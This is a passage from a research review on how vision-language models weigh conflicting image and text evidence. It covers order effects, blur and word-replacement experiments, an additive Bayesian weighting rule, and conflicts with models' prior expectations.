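| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +79.4 | +84.6 | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | +1.8 | +63.4 | 16% |
| GPT-4o | +4.4 | −19.1 | 19% |
| Qwen3-Omni | −38.2 | +79.3 | 49% |
| OmniVinci | −64.7 | +86.6 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −69.0 | +73.8 | 60% |
| InternVL3-8B | −93.0 | +58.8 | 67% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | −81.6 | −85.7 | 1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | −95.5 | −94.9 | 0% |

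Qwen2.5-VL-7B strongly favoured the text when the image came first, and favoured the image just as strongly when the text came first. Eight of the 13 models changed sides on ConflictQA when the order changed, and at least six did so on NQ-SWAP. Most open models followed whichever passage came second. The LLaVA models followed the typed passage in either position, and Claude followed the pictured one.

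Swings this large appear only when order and form vary together. When both passages came in the same form, the gap on ConflictQA stayed within about 20 points of zero for every model.

The results also depend on the passages used. OmniVinci's gap almost vanished on NQ-SWAP, where it was +0.9 with the image first and −0.8 with the text first. In NQ-SWAP, 98% of the paired passages differ only in the answer, while in ConflictQA none do. Lee and colleagues suspect that form matters more when the competing passages differ more, although the two datasets also differ in origin and style.

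### Does the later source win?

Most of the open models in Lee and colleagues' test followed the text more when it came after the image. Deng and colleagues found the opposite in Phi-3.5, which followed the text more when it came before the image.

In *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the disagreement to the layout of the prompt. When Deng and colleagues moved the text, they also moved the task instructions and the warning that the text might contain errors. Li and colleagues repeated that procedure with a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 1,000 questions about photographs. As Deng and colleagues had found, moving the image to the end lowered the share of image-supported answers, in this case from 42.6% to 28.9%.

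Li and colleagues then tested the model on 807 questions that it could answer from either source alone. Moving the image to the end lowered the image's share by 28.6 points in the original layout, but raised it by 9.5 points when the same instructions and warning stayed in front of both sources. The two earlier findings are compatible because they come from different manipulations. They did not rerun Phi-3.5, so the explanation is an inference for that model.

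Their main experiment uses ordinary photographs with hand-written false descriptions. The prompt tells the model to answer according to the image, and only the photograph and the description change places. These are the percentages of answers that match the photograph:

| Model and question set | Photograph alone | Photograph first | Photograph last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GQA | 91.5% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
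| Idefics3-8B, GQA | 89.6% | 41.0% | 67.7% |
| Pixtral-12B, GQA | 91.5% | 23.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, VQAv2 | 99.2% | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Idefics3-8B, VQAv2 | 97.5% | 66.9% | 95.0% |
| Pixtral-12B, VQAv2 | 97.1% | 61.7% | 75.8% |

Putting the photograph last helped by 12 to 28 points in every row. With speech recordings instead of photographs, three other models gained 10 to 28 points. But on GQA, a set of questions about the contents of scenes, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Pixtral still gave the description's answer more often than not, in either order and despite the instruction.

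Li and colleagues ran several controls to narrow down the cause of the order effect. When they replaced the false description with an unrelated one, the order effects on the photographs were less than 3 points, so the shift depends on the conflict. When they added an instruction to prioritise the image whenever the two disagreed, the order effect was between 89% and 145% of its original size. They also removed the photograph and swapped the order of a true and a false description. The effects ranged from −11 to +56 points, so a general pull towards later text may contribute in some models but can't explain why the order effect has a consistent direction. Nobody has yet shown which part of the network produces the order effect.

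Developers can run a quick check by reversing the order of the evidence, asking the question again, and treating a changed answer as a warning.

### Attempts to even out the preference

Lee and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance in four ways, mostly with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Prompting the model to consider both sources jointly narrowed its gap from −69.0 to −17.5 with the image first, and from +73.8 to +45.7 with the text first. The same prompt made GPT-5.4 far less balanced, widening its gap from +1.8 to +71.3 with the image first.

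Fine-tuning on 2,620 conflict examples worked better, but unevenly. The gap fell from +73.8 to +52.0 when the text came first, but barely changed when the image came first (−69.0 to −67.1). The model also became more selective when given one pictured passage at a time, following misleading passages in 83% of cases, down from 93%, and reliable ones in 84%, up from 80%.

The other two methods pushed the model towards text in general. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, barely changed the gap in the order where the model leaned towards the image, but moved it from −68.9 to −88.1 in the order where the model leaned towards the text. Steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it writes, lowered the gap at full strength from +77.8 to +60.0 with the text first and from −38.6 to −87.0 with the image first. Either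 method could have looked successful in an evaluation that used only one order.

Qwen2.5-VL normally resizes each picture as a whole, whereas LLaVA cuts it into tiles of 336 × 336 pixels and adds a small overview. When Lee and colleagues prepared Qwen's pictures in LLaVA's way, without changing Qwen's weights, its gap for single passages on NQ-SWAP fell from +9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's own −34.9. Resizing LLaVA's pictures by Qwen's rule moved LLaVA's gap only to −30.9.

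This shows that a preprocessing step can reverse a measured preference, possibly without changing which modality the model trusts. Fitting a long passage into small tiles can shrink the letters, so Qwen may have followed the pictured passages less because it couldn't read them as well. The transcription check covered only ordinary renderings, so it doesn't rule this out.

### Pictures, sentences and sounds

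Some newer models, called omni-modal, accept sound as well as images and text. Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, tested ten of them on 1,000 items. Each item combines a picture, a recording and a sentence, each on a different, unrelated subject. The sentence might be "the bird is squawking" while the picture shows a vehicle and the recording is of a musical instrument. The model chooses which of three labels best describes what the item is "mainly about".

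Eight of the ten models chose the picture's label in more than half of the cases. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 82%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the picture in 72% and the sentence in only 7%. Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 each chose the sentence in 52%. No model chose the recording in more than 21% of cases. When only a picture and a sentence were present, all ten models favoured the picture.

Yan and colleagues present this as a departure from the text dominance of earlier vision-language models. However, the task changed along with the models. Earlier tests asked questions with a right answer, such as the colour of the sky, so a model that followed a false passage got the answer wrong. The newer task asks what a mixed example is mainly about, which has no right answer, and choosing a detailed picture over a sentence of a few words seems reasonable. The sentence also makes no claim about the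 picture, so the two do not contradict each other.

The omni-modal design does not bring a stable preference for images either. OmniVinci favoured the image on most of Yan and colleagues' items, but in Lee and colleagues' test its score moved from −64.7 to +86.6 when the passage shown as an image came last instead of first. Yan and colleagues randomised the order of the answer options but report no test of input order.

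### Written words inside the picture

When a model favours a passage of text shown as an image, it may be favouring images or writing, since the passage is both. Tests modelled on the Stroop effect help to separate the two preferences by putting written words and non-verbal visual evidence in the same picture.

In the original experiment, people named the ink colour of words such as "red" printed in green. Naming 100 ink colours this way took 110.3 seconds, against 63.3 seconds for plain coloured squares, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). The ink colours did not slow people down when they read the words instead.

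In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) first tested CLIP and SigLIP-2, networks that score how well a caption fits an image. Vision-language models often use such networks as their vision encoders. On 90 pictures of colour words in a conflicting ink, CLIP picked the right caption for the word 97.8% of the time and for the ink about 20% of the time. When the researchers scrambled the letters into nonsense, CLIP picked the right ink caption about 78% of the time. It could evidently detect the colour, but a readable word overrode it.

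When asked "What color is the word in this image?", most models that answer in text usually gave the written word. Only LLaVA, which consistently follows typed passages in other tests, named the ink color more often than the word, in 54.4% of cases. The question is ambiguous, and a clearer one sometimes helped. Qwen2-VL-7B named the ink color in 60.0% of cases when asked for "the ink color of the text", but in only 31.1% when told in a longer prompt to ignore the written word. Across nine other wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%.

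A larger study found a weaker effect for colours. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, tested 47 models with up to 110 billion parameters. One task used realistic pictures of objects with false labels written on them, such as a tennis racket labelled "skateboard". The models had to read the label in some trials and name the object in others. Average accuracy was 82.0% for the label and 72.1% for the object, and 35 of the 47 models were clearly better at reading. With colour words, however, 37 of the 43 models compared were about equally good at reading the word and naming the colour. Teker and colleagues tested older and mostly smaller models with open questions, which may explain the difference.

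Neither study sets an image against a typed passage, so neither measures text-following as defined here. They do suggest that writing often outweighs other content in a picture. If so, a model that follows a passage shown as an image could still be relying on words, and the result wouldn't be evidence that it will also believe a photograph.

### Is the preference an artefact of the test?

Lee and colleagues conclude that a preference for one modality comes from the design of the test, not from a lasting trait of the model. The evidence supports this conclusion for many models. Reversing the order of the sources, moving the instructions or resizing the picture was enough to change which modality a model appeared to favour, even though the content stayed the same.

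The claim goes too far for the models at either end, however. Every model in their experiment faced the same setup, so the setup can't explain the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA. Claude had a positive gap in all six combinations of question set and arrangement, while both LLaVA models had a negative gap in all six. Testing a single arrangement can therefore reveal a good deal about LLaVA, though it reveals very little about Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA's result also holds beyond pictured passages. In Deng and colleagues' test, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT model (LLaVA-NeXT is another name for LLaVA-1.6) followed false descriptions of photographs in 86% of the conflicts it decided.

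The findings apply to photographs to different degrees. The order effect runs in the same direction with photographs, as Li and colleagues' experiment shows, but it is smaller, and models often still favour the text. The preference for a single passage shown as an image has no counterpart with photographs, because no typed text has exactly the same content as a photograph. Lee and colleagues tested no photographs or charts, which they name as a limitation.

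Findings from one kind of image may not transfer to another. Ghosh and colleagues made either the text or the image harder to read. Five of six open models reacted more strongly to damaged text when the image showed an arithmetic problem, but all six reacted more strongly to a damaged image when it showed a chart. GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent commercial model, showed the same reversal in its answers. Replacing the charts with pictures of plain tables did not restore the arithmetic pattern, so even two kinds of image that contain mostly writing and numbers can give opposite results.

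## Experiments that weaken the image or the text by degrees

When both sources are intact, a model may follow the passage because it provides stronger evidence, or because the model favors text in general. Researchers can separate these causes by keeping the conflict the same and damaging one source in steps. The level of damage at which the model switches to the other source shows how much evidence each source must provide for the model to follow it.

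### A method from research on human perception

Psychologists developed this approach to study conflicts between the senses. In 1964 Irvin Rock and Jack Victor had people grasp an object while looking at it through a lens that distorted its size. They mostly judged its size by sight, an effect known as visual capture. *Effects of Haptic Information on the Perception of Dynamic 3-D Movement* recounts that Morton Heller later blurred people's view with stained glass, and sight lost much of its influence over touch. Vision had dominated in Rock and Victor's experiment at least partly because it was the clearer source.

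Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested this idea in 2002 by asking people to judge an object's width by sight and touch. As the experimenters added visual noise, people relied less on sight and more on touch, according to *The effect of active hand movement on visually perceived depth direction*. The results closely matched a formula that *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* sets out:

combined estimate = w_sight × seen width + w_touch × felt width

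w_sight = (1/σ²_sight) / (1/σ²_sight + 1/σ²_touch)

The two weights add up to 1, and σ² is the variance of the estimates a person makes with one sense alone. If both senses are right on average and their errors are independent and normally distributed, these weights give the most precise unbiased estimate.

Suppose an object looks 50 mm wide and feels 54 mm wide, with a standard deviation of 1 mm for sight and 2 mm for touch. Sight gets a weight of 0.8, and the combined estimate is 50.8 mm. If blur raises the standard deviation for sight to 4 mm, its weight falls to 0.2 and the estimate rises to 53.2 mm. The person uses the same rule both times, although an observer might say that sight dominated in the first case and touch in the second.

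People don't follow the formula perfectly. In some experiments they relied on vision more than its reliability justified, and listeners differed in how they weighted sight and sound. Psychologists added parameters to account for these departures, and Barua and colleagues did the same for vision-language models.

### Blurring the picture

A simple version of the experiment comes from Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*. They used MC², a set of 2,000 conflicts between photographs and passages. In one item, the photograph shows a dark-haired man running, while the passage describes him standing at the edge of a soccer field with a clipboard. The researchers blurred the photographs at three strengths, left the passages intact and tested Qwen3-VL-8B:

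| Blur radius | Correct with image alone | Image's answer under conflict | Text's answer under conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 47.3% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 40.0% | 49.3% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 14.1% | 74.0% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 3.2% | 84.7% |

The strongest blur lowered the model's accuracy by 20 points when it had only the image. But when the text contradicted the image, the model almost stopped giving the image's answer. On at least 62% of the questions, it could still find that answer in the blurred photograph but did not give it when the passage was present. It gave the text's answer almost as often as it did with no photograph (87.9%).

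Accuracy is too coarse to explain this drop. A model that barely favours the right answer for a blurred photograph still counts as correct, but a much weaker conflicting passage will change its answer than if the photograph were sharp.

Accuracy also doesn't explain the differences between models. Pan and colleagues found that, on the undamaged items, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL3-8B were about as accurate as Qwen3-VL-8B with either source alone. But these three gave the text's answer in 55% to 57% of conflicts and the image's in only 30% to 33%. They may have been less certain of what they saw, or they may have given images less weight. A blur series for a single model can't distinguish these explanations.

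### Relative uncertainty and the balance point

A year earlier, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that built ConText-VQA, measured certainty directly in *When Modalities Conflict*. They drew coloured shapes on a white background and made each image harder in 14 steps, from one large shape to a tiny one among 70 others, many of which overlapped it. They also wrote text at three levels of difficulty. The easiest states that the triangle is blue, the next states that the triangle is the same colour as a pentagon and then that the pentagon is blue, and the hardest compares the triangle's colour to that of a real object, such as a US mailbox.

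The researchers gave each source to the model separately and measured its uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ p × log p

The sum runs over every token the model could produce as its answer, and p is that token's probability. Entropy is near zero when one answer has almost all the probability, and rises as the probability spreads out. The relative uncertainty of the text is then

ΔH = 2 × (H_text − H_image) / (H_text + H_image).

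ΔH ranges from −2, when the model is far more certain with the text, to +2, when it is far more certain with the image. For example, ΔH is −1 when the entropy is 0.3 for the text and 0.9 for the image.

All six models, from the LLaVA and Qwen families, followed the text steadily less often as ΔH rose. Deng and colleagues had seen a similar pattern by sorting existing questions by certainty, but here the researchers created the differences in difficulty themselves. *Beyond Fixed Biases*, the 2026 conference version of the study, reports that the trend also holds with other measures of uncertainty.

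The position of the curve differed between models. Zhang and colleagues define a model's balance point as the value of ΔH at which it follows the image and the text equally often. A model with no preference for either source would have a balance point of zero. The Qwen models had negative balance points, so the text had to be clearly easier than the image before they followed it half the time. The LLaVA models' balance points were close to zero or positive.

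Simple counts of answers can misrank models by their preference for images. Qwen2.5-VL had a more negative balance point than Qwen2-VL, meaning that it kept following the image even when the text was considerably easier. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often, but these particular images were also easier for it to read.

Zhang and colleagues describe the balance point as a measure of a stable, inherent preference. In their appendix, however, the same models' balance points shift significantly between datasets, which weakens that claim. ΔH depends only on the ratio of the two entropies, so entropies of 0.01 and 0.03 give the same ΔH as 0.5 and 1.5, although the model is nearly certain of both answers in the first case and unsure of both in the second.

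The falling curve doesn't show how a model reaches its decision, either. A model would produce such a curve whether it always adopted the answer it was surer of or blended the evidence from the image and the text.

The balance point is still useful for choosing fine-tuning examples. *Beyond Fixed Biases* reports that fine-tuning a model to prefer one source works poorly if the examples are easy cases in which one modality dominates. Training on cases near the balance point generalised better.

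### Damaging both sources at once

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman designed their October 2026 study to find out whether models blend the image and the text or switch between them. Their 2,765 conflicts include 1,000 questions about scanned documents (from DocVQA) and 1,000 about photographs (from VQAv2). Both sets use false passages that Deng and colleagues wrote. The other 765 use everyday scenes from RealworldQA, for which Gemini 3 Flash wrote new passages. The researchers tested four small open models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash.

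The researchers resized the images to about the same number of pixels so that a given blur would have a similar effect on a document scan and a photograph. They then blurred each image at radii of 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels, and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the words in each passage with random words from the same dataset. Combining the six blur levels with the six replacement levels gave 36 versions of every conflict.

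On average, preferences moved smoothly towards the image's answer as the passage got worse, and towards the text's answer as the image got worse. But on documents, even the mildest blur switched Qwen3.5-4B's preference from the image to the text, presumably because blur quickly makes small print unreadable. Its preferences changed more gradually on photographs and everyday scenes.

An average that changes smoothly can hide sudden changes on individual items. If a single word in the passage gives the answer, random replacement leaves the answer intact until that word is replaced. Barua and colleagues therefore measured how much each damaged passage and each damaged image shifted the model's output on every item, and used these measurements to try to predict which one the model would favor on that item when given both.

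### Deriving the additive rule

The prediction starts from Bayes' rule, which describes how to update a belief when new evidence arrives. Let T be the text's answer, V the image's answer, t the passage and v the image. The question stays the same throughout. For the text's answer, Bayes' rule gives

P(T | t, v) = P(t, v | T) × P(T) / P(t, v).

The left side is the probability of the text's answer given both sources. On the right, P(t, v | T) is the probability of receiving this passage and this image if the text's answer is true, and P(T) is the probability of that answer before any evidence. The same equation holds for V. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(t, v), and taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

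s = ln [P(T | t, v) / P(V | t, v)] = ln [P(t, v | T) / P(t, v | V)] + ln [P(T) / P(V)].

Here s is the model's log-odds with both sources present, and the last term is the prior.

The first assumption is conditional independence. It means that the model treats the two sources as separate witnesses: once the true answer is fixed, the content of the passage makes no difference to which image is likely. The joint probability then splits into a product, P(t, v | T) = P(t | T) × P(v | T), and its logarithm splits into a sum:

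s = ln [P(t | T) / P(t | V)] + ln [P(v | T) / P(v | V)] + prior.

Nobody can observe the first two terms directly, but one can work them out. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds with the passage alone equal the first term plus the prior. Subtracting the prior therefore leaves the text's evidence strength, e_T. The same subtraction with the image alone gives e_V, which is usually negative because the image favours the other answer. A perfectly calibrated observer would simply add everything up:

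s = e_T + e_V + prior.

The second assumption allows for bias. It gives each modality a fixed weight that applies to all examples, b_T for text and b_V for images:

s = b_T × e_T + b_V × e_V + prior.

Damaging a source affects only its evidence strength. The modality weights describe how the model treats that evidence when it has both sources. A ratio b_T/b_V above 1 means the model gives text more weight.

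The blue-sky example from the start of this report shows how different weights can change a model's answer even when the evidence and prior stay the same. The passage had an evidence strength of +3.58, the photograph −2.51, and the prior was −1.39. With both weights equal to 1, these sum to −0.32, so the probability of "grey" is 0.42 and the model leans towards "blue". Barua and colleagues fitted weights of 0.855 for text and 0.590 for images to Qwen2.5-VL-3B on photographs. These weights raise the sum to +0.19 and the probability of "grey" to 0.55. Their weights for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.426 for text and 0.756 for images, lower the probability to 0.15.

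All of these fitted weights are below 1, so a source influences the model less when it competes with another source than when it is alone. Part of this may be statistical, since noisy measurements tend to pull fitted weights towards zero. When the researchers fitted the rule to averages for each level of damage, most weights rose, and several of the image weights were near or above 1.

### How well the rule predicts

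To test the rule, Barua and colleagues fitted the two weights using only the 11 versions in which at most one source was damaged. They then predicted the model's preferences on new questions in the other 25 versions, where both were damaged. The table compares the additive rule with four alternatives. R² is the share of the variation in log-odds that a rule accounts for, so 1 means a perfect prediction.

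| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more certain source | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence with equal weights | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Additive rule with fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Additive rule plus an interaction term | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Additive rule with a free prior and constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

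The additive rule accounts for 69% to 86% of the variation. Adding the interaction term, which lets the strength of one source change the influence of the other, barely improves the fit. Letting the prior's weight vary improves the fit slightly for Qwen3.5-4B, which gives its prior about half to two-thirds of the weight that Bayes' rule requires.

The researchers take the first rule's poor result as evidence that models blend the sources instead of switching to the more certain one. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the switching rule has no adjustable weights and the additive rule has two. Adding the evidence with equal weights, which also leaves nothing to adjust, beats switching by only 0.03 to 0.11.

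A random forest, a statistical method that can learn switches and interactions from the data, provides better support for blending. Trained on the same three measurements across all 36 versions, it improved on the additive rule's R² by at most 0.015. If the vision-language models mostly switched, the forest should have done much better.

Next, the researchers blacked out random pixels instead of blurring the image, and had a language model write progressively weaker passages instead of replacing words. In one example, the image shows a skier on Fischer skis. The original passage says that the name "Rossignol" is clearly visible, later versions mention partial lettering and then French sports gear, and the last doesn't mention a brand. Each version is fluent and plausible, unlike a passage with random words in it.

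Without refitting, the weights fitted to blur and word replacement still gave R² values of 0.68 to 0.85, within 0.021 of the values from newly fitted weights. This is the strongest evidence that the weights reflect something about the model and not just one kind of damage. They carry over less well between question sets. Qwen2.5-VL-3B weights the two modalities almost equally on documents (a ratio of 1.06) but gives text more weight on photographs (1.45), so a developer would need to measure the weights on the kind of material the model will handle.

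The rule also held for three larger models, with R² values of 0.87 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 0.82 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.76 for Gemma3-12B. Compared with the smaller models, the weights moved towards images in Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma3 but hardly changed in Qwen3.5. The ratios fell from between 1.06 and 1.45 in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to between 0.97 and 1.03 in the 7B version, and from between 0.96 and 1.27 in the smaller Gemma3 model to between 0.80 and 0.90 in Gemma3-12B.

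### How a model can favour images and still follow the text

Qwen3.5-4B gives images more weight than text on all three question sets, yet it often follows the text because the passages supply much stronger evidence. The table below divides the average size of the text's evidence by that of the image's, then multiplies the result by the ratio of the text's weight to the image's. A product above 1 means the text contributes more to the decision.

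| Question set | Evidence, text/image | Weight, text/image | Contribution, text/image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (DocVQA) | 1.44 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Photographs (VQAv2) | 2.03 | 0.56 | 1.14 |
| Everyday scenes (RealworldQA) | 2.88 | 0.68 | 1.94 |

On the everyday scenes, a passage alone moved the model's log-odds by 4.77 on average, and an image alone moved them by 1.65 in the other direction. The weights were 0.477 for the text and 0.707 for the image, so their contributions were 2.27 and 1.17 (calculated from unrounded values). The image's larger weight was not enough to make up for its weaker evidence. On documents, the two contributions nearly cancelled out.

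The text gave every model stronger evidence than the image did on every question set, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.8, mostly because the passages state their answers outright. The models favoured the intended answer on 92% to 96% of items when given only the undamaged passage, and on 69% to 91% when given only the undamaged image.

Barua and colleagues conclude that the "blind faith in text" in Deng and colleagues' study results largely from stronger textual evidence. Their data support this well for the small models they tested. Of the conflicts, 72% use Deng and colleagues' passages. Gemma3-4B strongly favoured the text even though it weighted image and text almost equally on documents and photographs.

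Still, this doesn't make the text-following reasonable. Evidence strength measures how far a source moves the model, whether or not the source is reliable. If a model believes any passage it receives, even a worthless passage will register as strong evidence, and under the rule the model's text-following will then count as a response to evidence rather than a bias. Judging whether a model trusts text too much also requires knowing how often the passages are right, but in these conflicts neither answer counts as correct.

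In Pezeshkpour and colleagues' experiments, models shifted from relying on the formula to relying on the plot as the polynomials became harder. Under the additive rule, the formula may have provided weaker evidence, or the models may have given text less weight. Measuring the strength of each source's evidence in the same way at every level of difficulty would distinguish these explanations, but nobody has yet done so.

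### Limits of the additive rule

All seven models in the study are open and have at most 12 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the largest models follow the same rule.

The measure also forces a choice between two answers. A model that would say the image and text conflict is still scored on "blue" versus "grey". Barua and colleagues again offered only the two options when they let the models reason first.

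When two signals differ too much, people may conclude that they come from separate sources and stop combining them, which psychologists call causal inference. A careful reader of the blue-sky example might decide that the passage describes a different day. The additive rule can't represent this, because it treats the image and the text as evidence about the same fact however strongly they disagree. Neither the interaction term nor the random forest improved the predictions much, so the tested models probably do little of this.

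Blur and blacked-out pixels remove evidence and so push e_V towards zero, whereas an optimised adversarial perturbation can create strong evidence for a false answer. The study used no adversarial damage, so it doesn't show whether the fitted weights would still hold for such an image.

### Models that copy the text

When a question has only two possible answers, a model can't give one in between, as a person does when an object's width looks different from how it feels. Experiments with numerical answers let researchers see when a model blends the image and the text.

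An early example is *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025), which used a benchmark called BayesBench to test nine models. In one task, the model estimates the position of a marker on a line, shown as an image, a row of text characters, or both. The two versions agree, so the test measures how well a model combines sources rather than which one it trusts when they conflict. Llama-4 Maverick did best with both sources on every task that used images. GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect with text alone but used the images inefficiently, making larger errors than an optimal combination of its own single-source answers would have produced.

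In September 2026, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* added conflict to this kind of task. Six models estimated the position of a blurry marker on a ruled line, using an image of the line and a sentence that gave an interval for the marker's position. The researchers varied the blur in six steps and the width of the interval in six steps, from an exact value to half the length of the line. They made the image and the sentence disagree by 0.05 or 0.10.

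The model's answer shows how much weight it gave each source. If the image shows the marker at 0.40, the text's interval is centred on 0.50 and the model answers 0.43, the answer is seven-tenths of the way from the text's value to the image's, so the image's weight is 0.7. The researchers compared these weights with those of an ideal observer that reads the image as precisely as the model does. In the table, a slope of 1 means the model adjusts its weights as much as the ideal observer does when the quality of the sources changes, and a slope of 0 means it doesn't adjust them at all.

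| Model | Slope, all positions in the interval equally likely | Slope, positions near the middle more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.11 | 0.23 |

All six models gave the image more weight when it deserved more, but most adjusted too little. The size of the shortfall depends on what one assumes about the sentence. The first column fits the sentence's wording better, because an interval doesn't suggest that the middle is the most likely position. The prompt also matters. When the researchers removed the instruction to combine the two sources, the slopes for the five models they retested ranged from 0.21 to 0.71.

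The individual answers look much less like blending. Depending on the model, between 39% and 78% of them were exactly the midpoint of the stated interval. An average image weight of 0.3 often came from a model copying the text in most trials and reading the image in the rest. In human experiments on sight and touch, researchers usually interpret such an average as a compromise within each judgement, which would be wrong here.

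This seems to contradict Barua and colleagues' finding that models blend the two sources, but the studies measured different stages. Barua and colleagues measured probabilities before the model answered, while the ruler experiment recorded the answer itself. A model could combine the evidence from both sources into probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and still have to output one number. If its candidates are the text's value and the image's value, it will never output a value in between. Nobody has tested this explanation by measuring both the probabilities and the answer in the same task.

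When the image became hard to read, some models ignored it almost completely. Without the ruler's markings, five of the six models gave the image an average weight between 0.00 and 0.07, whereas the ideal observer would have given it between 0.02 and 0.20. Qwen3-VL-32B also relied too much on a clean image, giving it a weight of 0.70 even when the sentence stated an exact value.

The same researchers also tested the prior, which Barua and colleagues measured but did not manipulate. They recoloured objects in photographs, such as making a banana purple, and then drained the colour in steps. They asked for the colour of "the banana" or of "the object", so that only the first question brought in what the model knows about bananas. The models reported the altered colour in 64% to 79% of the clean images. Naming the object lowered the probability of that answer by 4 to 9 percentage points.

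If the prior adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, it should matter relatively more as the visual evidence fades, and it did in five of the six models. Compared with leaving the object unnamed, naming it reduced the probability of the altered colour by a relative 6% to 12% with clean images and 10% to 36% at the fourth level of fading. The experiment supports the direction of the effect but not the exact rule, because a Bayesian prediction built from each model's own prior and evidence failed a calibration check.

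## When the image contradicts what the model already expects

In most of the experiments so far, a passage of text conflicted with the image. Many everyday prompts contain only a picture and a question, as do many attack experiments, including the one in which Zini and colleagues made models describe a tank as an ambulance. Without informative text, only the model's prior expectations can conflict with the image. The strength of those expectations affects how often the model misreports a real but unusual scene and how much they help it resist a deceptive one.

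### Scenes that defy common knowledge

For *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), Ortu, Jin and colleagues built a dataset called WHOOPS-AHA from 500 pictures of implausible scenes. For each picture, GPT-4o wrote a neutral sentence that stops just before the odd detail, some endings that fit common knowledge, and others that fit the picture. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, and its sentence is "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, "moon" dropped to 17% and "sun" reached 26%. In Gemma3-12B, "moon" fell from 100% to 0.02% and "sun" reached 44%.

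The researchers kept only the items on which a model preferred the common-knowledge word without a picture, which left 436 for LLaVA-NeXT and 432 for Gemma3. With the picture present, the models followed the image roughly three times out of four. LLaVA-NeXT still preferred the common-knowledge word in 27% of cases and Gemma3 in 24%, though the paper elsewhere gives 18% for Gemma3.

To find out what decides which word the model answers with, Ortu and colleagues measured which of the two words each attention head's output favoured. They selected the 20 heads that most favoured the picture's word and the 20 that most favoured the common-knowledge word. In LLaVA-NeXT, the first group directed 61% of its attention to the image and the second group 29%. The researchers then weakened the first group's attention to the image and strengthened the second group's attention to the text. Common-knowledge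 answers rose from 27% to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT and from 18% to 83% in Gemma3. The opposite change lowered them to 16% in LLaVA-NeXT.

These heads can shift the choice, but the intervention was extreme. At full strength it multiplied the attention weights on the image by −2, although they are never negative in normal operation. It also pushed the common-knowledge word from an average rank of 3 to 31 among all the words LLaVA-NeXT could produce next. That word ranked above the competing word more often, but the model would often have written something else.

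LLaVA-NeXT also gave far more answers based on common knowledge when the researchers deleted the 10% to 30% of image patches that the first group of heads attended to most. Deleting the same number of random patches changed little, which suggests that the decisive evidence is in a small part of the image.

### How often the image wins

Vankadaru and DuTell extended the test to eleven open models and 2,320 conflicts. They used the 500 WHOOPS-AHA items, 600 questions about unusual pictures from a set called ViLP, and 1,220 pictures of objects with the wrong colour or size from Visual CounterFact. On the WHOOPS pictures, the image win rate ranged from 64% for Emu3 to 82% for Idefics2. The other sets gave very different rates:

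| Model | WHOOPS scenes | ViLP questions | Wrong colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics2-8B | 81.6% | 49.9% | 95.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80.6% | 71.6% | 98.1% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 78.7% | 39.7% | 97.8% |
| LFM2-VL-3B | 77.1% | 55.1% | 97.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 74.5% | 75.6% | 98.3% |
| Fuyu-8B | 67.5% | 47.3% | 96.0% |
| Emu3 | 64.1% | 24.1% | 96.3% |

Emu3 almost always accepted an object in the wrong colour, but it followed its expectations instead of the picture for three quarters of the ViLP images. A model's image win rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which pictures were used. In the three LLaVA-type models checked, the wins did depend on the picture, since 90% to 99% of them disappeared when a blank grey image replaced it.

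### Two cues: a clear image and a weak prior

Vankadaru and DuTell then tried to predict when the image wins. They blurred each picture or added noise to it at several strengths, and measured the prior by giving the model the sentence without the picture. Their model of the decision is a logistic regression with two cues:

log-odds that the image wins = a × ln τ − b × π + c

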